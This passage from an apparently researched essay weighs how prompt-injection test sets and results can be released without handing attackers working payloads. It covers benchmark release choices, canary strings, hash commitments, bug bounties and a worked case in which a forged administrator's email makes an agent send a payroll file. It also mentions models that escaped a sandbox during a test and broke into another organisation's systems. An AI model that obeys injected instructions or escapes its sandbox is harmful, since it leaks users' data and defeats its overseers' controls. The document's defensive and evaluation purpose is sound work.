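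Miessler replies that an incomplete defence can still be worth having. Developers who know how attacks work can add controls, and stopping even half of the attacks would meaningfully reduce risk. Competent attackers already know how to build a program that combines and revises attack strings, and AI keeps making this easier. Miessler compares the published prompts to Metasploit, a public collection of working exploits that people once condemned on similar grounds and that defenders now use routinely.

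Miessler says that he and some colleagues may share a technique, a category or a new class of attack, but they keep back the exact strings that worked on a customer. This distinction fits the transfer results quite well. Unlike a general example of a forged notice, a string that has just worked against a customer's agent is known to work on a live target and may contain details of that customer's tools. Miessler's account covers too few people to establish what the industry as a whole does.

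Miessler also cites research suggesting that sharing offensive tools helps defenders more than attackers, but calls the results mixed. Miessler's own AI system did this research by having dozens of agents argue each side, without measuring any attacks.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication helps attackers less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or cannot use it, and helps defenders more if a good remedy exists and can spread quickly. Disclosing software flaws often favours defence for these reasons, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that the same holds for AI research.

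The effects of publishing exact attack text vary from one text to another, but a decision to publish or withhold an entire corpus treats every text alike. Nearly everyone already has the standard command to ignore earlier instructions, so printing it again gives attackers nothing new, and developers can use it to check that a filter is switched on. Few attackers have a new template that beats the most resistant models, but anyone could paste it once it was published, and the remedy is to retrain or redesign an agent, which may take months.

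### How much harm publication adds

Nobody has measured how many successful attacks happen because of a published payload. The transfer experiment measured what copied text can do under favourable conditions, and the scans counted the injections people have planted. Neither compares attackers who had the text with attackers who did not.

An automated attacker would make that comparison fairly easy. Chen and colleagues' system could run on the same 1,024 tasks from three starting points: the exact text, a one-sentence description of its technique, and the attacker's goal alone. Suppose it needed an average of 10 attempts with the exact text, 11 with the description and 30 with only the goal. Withholding the text but publishing the description would then protect almost nobody. If it also needed 30 attempts with the description, the attacker's advantage would come from the exact wording, and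 withholding the text would triple the number of attempts needed.

The answer for a capable automated attacker might not hold for an unskilled person, who has more to gain from text that is ready to paste. It also wouldn't show how many people would try an attack only because somebody had published one. Counting them would require evidence from real incidents. Investigators who recover a payload could help by comparing it with public collections and recording the result, even when they find no match.

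## Ways to release a test set without releasing every attack

Testers have to decide what to publish without knowing how much harm the exact attack text would add. They can release the attacks, environments, scoring software and run records separately, since these have different uses. They can also publish some parts and share others with only a few people.

Six releases cover most of the options. Debenedetti and colleagues published all of AgentDojo. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins et al., 2024) published attacks from an online game in which players try to trick a model into opening one another's accounts. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) published the attacks from a competition against an email assistant. Gray Swan divided its competition data among several groups, and Shaw has delayed releasing the attacks. *AgentKillChain* (O'Connor, 2026) published the attacks but withheld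 the run records.

| Test set | Public | Withheld | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tasks, attacks and code | Nothing | Any result, by running the test again |
| Tensor Trust | 563,349 attacks, 118,377 defences and the models' replies | A few entries that broke the game's terms | Which attacks worked, and how each player's attempts changed |
| LLMail-Inject | 208,095 distinct attacks, the platform and labels | One Microsoft detector | The published figures, using the detector's saved verdicts |
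| Gray Swan | Scenarios, judges and 95 attacks | Most attacks, which some developers and governments receive | The scoring method, and results on the 95 attacks |
| Shaw's tests | Software and method | Attacks and the results of each case, for now | How the software scores a run |
| AgentKillChain | Attacks and the scores of each run | Full records of the runs | The attacks and the totals, but not whether each score is right |

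### Full publication

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use AgentDojo to develop new injections but believe the benefits far outweigh this risk, though they measured neither. Abdelnabi and colleagues also acknowledge the risk, and they offer some evidence of a benefit. They used the attacks from the first phase of their competition to strengthen their defences, and in the second phase no attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini with all the defences switched on. But they already had the attacks, so this shows the value of giving attacks to defenders, which doesn't require publishing them. They also changed several defences at once, so they can't tell how much the attack data contributed.

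Publication lets anyone test a new model. Replayed attacks from LLMail-Inject succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5 mini and 22.8% against GPT-5, while attacks from older agent test sets succeeded against GPT-5 at most 0.2% of the time. About 3,000 of the LLMail-Inject attacks are labelled as having evaded the defences and triggered the email tool. Defenders can use these as a difficult test, but attackers can also find them without searching through the other 205,000.

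Most of the payloads are only instructions to send a fixed word to a test address, which limits the damage from copying them unchanged. But when a language model rewrote successful attacks for other goals, 28% made the older GPT-4o upload a file and 45% made it delete calendar entries.

The game Tensor Trust gives some evidence of how quickly people copy attacks. Players could see the attacks on their own accounts and reuse the best ones. Over nine weeks, they moved from simple requests to a role-playing trick, and then to a rare word fragment that confused GPT-3.5. The game rewarded copying, so this doesn't show how many criminals would copy a published attack. Toyer and colleagues adapted some of the attacks to real chatbots and writing tools, and disclosed those examples before releasing the data.

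### Gray Swan's split release

Dziemian and colleagues published the scenarios and judges so that researchers could write their own attacks and score them the same way. Researchers can also request an evaluation on the full benchmark. All 95 public attacks succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, but none transferred to a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, calls them "safe to publish without compromising proprietary systems".

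This reasoning covers only the closed models. The 95 attacks have already worked on Qwen3 VL, so anyone running it is exposed, and users of other open-weight models may be too. In the transfer experiment, attacks on Qwen3 VL succeeded 25–64% of the time against the more vulnerable models. The 95 are probably weaker than that, because the range includes attacks that also beat closed models. But Gray Swan did not require the 95 to fail on other open-weight models, such as Kimi K2 or DeepSeek V3.1.

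Even the evidence about closed models is limited, because the experiment ran each attack only once per model. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of success on each of the ten closed models, independently. It would fail on all ten with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, so it could easily pass Gray Swan's filter.

The filter also makes the 95 attacks a poor test of those closed models, which have already resisted all of them. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe a similar problem with another competition, whose organisers released only some of the attacks they had classed as lower quality.

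The participating developers receive the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models. Gray Swan holds back the rest so that developers can't train on the whole benchmark. The drawback is that Anthropic's competitors don't receive the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, which transferred best to other models. Gray Swan also sells attack testing, so it has a commercial reason to keep a private collection.

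The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI receive the full data, so they can run the whole benchmark themselves. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* confirms the arrangement and says the data will help improve CAISI's own security measurements. CAISI does not announce an audit of Gray Swan's scores, and it would not be a fully independent auditor because it helped design the analysis. For now, most readers have to trust the published totals.

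### Delayed attacks and redacted records

Shaw plans to release the attacks and the results of each case when the archival version of the paper is public. No vendor can use the delay to write a patch, so its main benefit is keeping the attacks out of circulation and training data for longer.

Meanwhile, readers can't use the saved traces to check Shaw's own results, including the size of the scoring error described earlier.

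O'Connor made the opposite choice with AgentKillChain, which tests whether hostile text can persist in an agent's memory and affect later tasks. The attack prompts are public, but O'Connor withheld the records of what the models received and wrote because they could contain private system prompts or unsafe text. O'Connor ran 40 cases once on each of 45 models and flagged 25 of the 1,800 runs (1.39%) as unsafe.

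Because the prompts are public, readers can see that at least six of the eight attack families use the same attack text in all five of their cases. The set therefore contains far fewer than 40 different attacks, which the totals alone wouldn't show. But without the records, readers can't check whether the fixed scoring rules flagged the right 25 runs or missed others. They can run the cases again, though the models may have changed since. O'Connor acknowledges that exact replay requires the private records and that the public prompts may eventually end up in training data.

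### Descriptions, placeholders and restricted access

A tester can publish a description of each technique and withhold the attacks themselves. This may not stop an attacker who has a good language model. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read successful attacks in batches of ten and produce 12 families of techniques and a prompt for writing new attacks. GPT-5.4 then used that prompt to write 500 attacks, without seeing how the target models responded. Of these, 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2.

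Those results don't show how much the descriptions helped, because the researchers didn't have GPT-5.4 write another 500 attacks without the descriptions. The prompt was also designed to produce attacks, so a one-sentence description in a public report might help much less.

A sanitised case includes more detail, keeping the user's task, the injection point and the structure of the attack, but replaces the harmful instruction with a placeholder. Readers can judge whether the case is realistic and whether its success check makes sense. They can't reproduce the score, which may depend on the exact wording. A skilled attacker can still write the missing instruction.

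The tester can also give the full cases to people who ask for them and agree not to share them. This can't prevent a leak, and it lets the tester turn away critics. *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of how to detect test questions in training data, recommends setting aside a random part of a test set from the start and releasing it separately or on request. Producing a matching set later is expensive, as it was for GSM1k, a newer counterpart to a public set of maths questions.

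A stricter option is for the tester to run the hidden cases and give the developer only a score. This protects against less than it seems to. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, identify five ways in which a model can get a misleadingly good score, and argue that hiding a test set prevents only the first:

| Route | Example in a prompt-injection test |
|---|---|
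| Direct | The model trained on the test's payload |
| Derivative | The model trained on the published attack that the tester adapted |
| Temporal | The model trained on later reports that reveal how the tested attack turned out |
| Distributional | The payload is new, but the model has seen thousands like it |
| Acquired | The agent finds a description of the test while it is running |

The last route depends on each run, so whoever writes a test set can't rule it out in advance. The person running the test has to restrict the agent's access and inspect the traces. Even isolation can fail, as it did in July 2026, when models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their sandbox and broke into another organisation's systems. The testers had deliberately relaxed some safety settings, and accounts differ on whether the models reached the answers.

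Running a hidden test can also reveal it to a developer that hosts the model, so the tester needs an agreement that the developer will not keep the payloads or train on them.

### Marker strings

A marker string, often called a canary string, is a unique sequence of characters that a tester adds to every file in a test set. Developers can search their training data for it and remove the files that contain it. If a model reproduces the string, it has probably trained on some of the test files.

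A marker works only if developers cooperate. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that it won't stop a developer who wants to train on the test to raise a score. Few test sets have a marker, and according to *Excess Separability*, four well-known ones, including MMLU, don't. The marker is also lost if someone copies or paraphrases only the payload in a blog post.

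*AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests agents for discrimination, has a 28-character marker in its public repository and on every item in its private set. To catch imperfect copies, its software slides a window of the same length along the model's output and calculates

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{lev}(w,t)}{\max(|w|,|t|)}$$

Here $w$ is the text in the window, $t$ is the marker, and $\text{lev}$ is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. The vertical bars mean length. A copy with one wrong character scores 27/28, or about 96%.

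According to the paper, the private set must have leaked if a model reproduces the marker and its developer never had access to the public repository. That lack of access is hard to establish, because a developer may not know whether its training data included a copy of the repository. Separate markers for the public and private sets would avoid the problem. A tester could also give each recipient of the private set a different marker to help identify the source of a leak.

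In a prompt-injection test, the marker should be outside the text that the agent reads, so that it doesn't give the test away.

### Published hashes

If a tester keeps the attacks secret, readers may wonder whether the tester later removed the ones that made a favoured model look bad. The tester can address this with a cryptographic commitment, publishing a short value that depends on the hidden file and later revealing the file so that others can check it against the value. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a commitment must be hiding, meaning the published value reveals nothing about the file, and binding, meaning the tester can't feasibly produce a different file that matches the value.

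In a simple version, the tester combines the file $m$ with a long random value $r$ and publishes

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

where $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256 and the bars mean that one follows the other. To open the commitment, the tester releases $r$ and $m$, and anyone can calculate the hash and compare it with $c$. MD5, which Gray Swan used to find duplicates, would not be suitable because people can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash.

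The random value matters because many payloads are easy to guess. If a tester published only the hash of a short payload, an attacker could hash 10,000 likely wordings in less than a second and see whether one matched. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), which recommends commitments for settling disputes over who owns a model, calls for both a random value and an independent timestamp. Without the timestamp, a tester could create the commitment after seeing the results and backdate it.

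Anthropic uses hashes on a large scale for software flaws that its Claude models find in open-source projects. Anthropic (2026) listed 7,349 entries in its public ledger on November 2. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each entry is a hash of a document containing the flaw's description, the steps to reproduce it and a hash of the working demonstration. The details become public in stages:

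| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the project's maintainers | The hash and a commitment date |
| After it sends the report | The status, severity ratings and discovery date as well |
| After the disclosure period ends | The project and type of flaw, usually with the original document |

Readers can then hash the document and compare the result with the ledger. Anthropic marks withdrawn entries and leaves them in place, so it can't quietly delete a finding. But the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date it calculated or published the hash. To verify a date independently, a reader would need an archived copy of the ledger.

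A prompt-injection tester could copy this scheme by publishing a separate hash for each case and revealing old cases as new ones replace them. Shaw's software already records a hash of the whole test set with every run, which would show whether two models were tested on the same file. A hash can't show that the attacks were any good, that they reached the agent or that the scores were right. A tester could also publish hashes of ten test sets and reveal only the most flattering set, unless every hash stays on a public list.

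### Public, restricted and vendor records

*Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, by the research organisation TAIRC, proposes dividing a test's results into three records. TAIRC adapts the idea from general US guidance on reporting software flaws.

- **Public report:** the system and its version, the kinds of attack, the scoring rules, the results on ordinary tasks, the failures, the state of any fixes and the remaining risk.
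- **Restricted technical record:** the exact payloads, full transcripts, private configuration and any attacks that still work, for people who have to verify or repair the system.
- **Vendor package:** the least information the vendor needs to reproduce the problem, with the affected versions, the reasons for the severity rating and a plan for retesting.

TAIRC acknowledges the strong objection that a restricted record can be used to hide bad results. Vendors and institutions have sometimes cited security as a reason to suppress embarrassing findings.

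Recent cases support this concern. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to steal secrets through coding tools from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub. Anthropic paid $100, GitHub $500 and Google an undisclosed amount. None of them published a security advisory, so people using older versions might not have known they were at risk. Anthropic's ledger would not have solved this, because it covers flaws in other people's software.

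TAIRC pairs secrecy with reporting requirements. The public report must disclose any serious failure, name the affected version, and state whether a safeguard stopped the action or the agent completed it. It must also state whether the tester reproduced the failure and whether anyone has fixed it. The restricted record must keep inconvenient evidence, such as false alarms and disagreements between reviewers, and authorised independent reviewers must be able to inspect it.

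These duties are sensible, but TAIRC has no power to enforce them. An organisation that wants to hide a failure can also leave it out of the restricted record. Publishing a hash of each planned case before testing would make this harder, because it would be visible that a planned case had no result.

### Reporting an injection to a vendor

A tester who finds an attack that works on a real product can send the vendor package through the vendor's reporting programme. The rules differ between companies and change often.

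OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March. It covers attacks in which third-party text hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular kinds of jailbreak. Anyone testing MCP tools must follow the terms of the other companies involved. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* adds that the "victim" must be the researcher's own test account.

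The 50% threshold saves OpenAI's staff from investigating attacks they can't reproduce, but it excludes some serious ones. An email that hijacks 5% of the agents that read it falls below the threshold, yet an attacker could send it to thousands of people. A reporter also needs enough runs to show that an attack qualifies. Ten successes in 20 tries are consistent with a true rate from 30% to 70%.

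Anthropic has moved its vulnerability reporting to a public bug bounty on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, according to a notice dated May 7 (Anthropic, 2026). It requires steps detailed enough to reproduce the problem, and asks for one vulnerability per report unless the reporter has to combine several to show the damage. Anthropic also runs a separate model-safety programme, which researchers must apply to join and which sends technical flaws, such as SQL injection and path traversal, to a different reporting channel.

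These rules suit a single finding better than a whole test set. A tester with 60 near-copies of one attack should probably report the most reliable version and mention the others. The vendor needs the exact text to reproduce the attack, so even a tester who publishes no payloads has to keep it.

### One test, two entries

This example uses the 50 invented runs of the inbox case, in which a hostile email asks for the payroll file. We assume that the payload is a forged administrator's notice, and that after those runs the vendor changed the agent and the tester ran the case another 50 times.

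| Field | Public entry | Restricted entry |
|---|---|---|
| System | Email agent, with its model and version | The full system prompt and tool settings |
| User's task | Summarise the unread messages | The exact request and the simulated mailbox |
| Attack | A forged administrator's notice in an outsider's email | [instruction to send the payroll file to the attacker] |
| Success check | The agent sends the payroll file outside the company | The code for the check, with the dummy address |
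| First test | File sent in 5 of 50 runs; blocked in 4 more | All 50 traces |
| Told the user | In 2 of the 5 successful attacks | The 5 final replies |
| Ordinary task, no attack | Completed in 47 of 50 runs | All 50 traces |
| After the vendor's change | File sent in 1 of 50 runs | All 50 traces and details of the change |
| Commitment | Hash of the restricted entry for the first test, with an independent timestamp | The random value used in the hash |

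Readers can use the public counts, which an entry saying only "fixed" would leave out, to challenge the claim that the vendor has fixed the problem. The 95% interval for the attack success rate is about 4% to 21% before the change and 0.4% to 10.5% afterwards. These intervals overlap, so the change may have had no effect.

An attacker also learns from the public entry that a forged notice has worked on this agent about one time in ten. The attacker still has to write the notice, but a language model could probably help. If the attack still works often after the vendor's change, the tester could leave the technique out of the public entry for a fixed period but still report that an outsider's email can make the agent send private files.

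Readers can't check the scoring from the public entry, but an independent reviewer with access to the restricted entry could read the traces and confirm that the tester counted only the five runs in which the agent sent the file.
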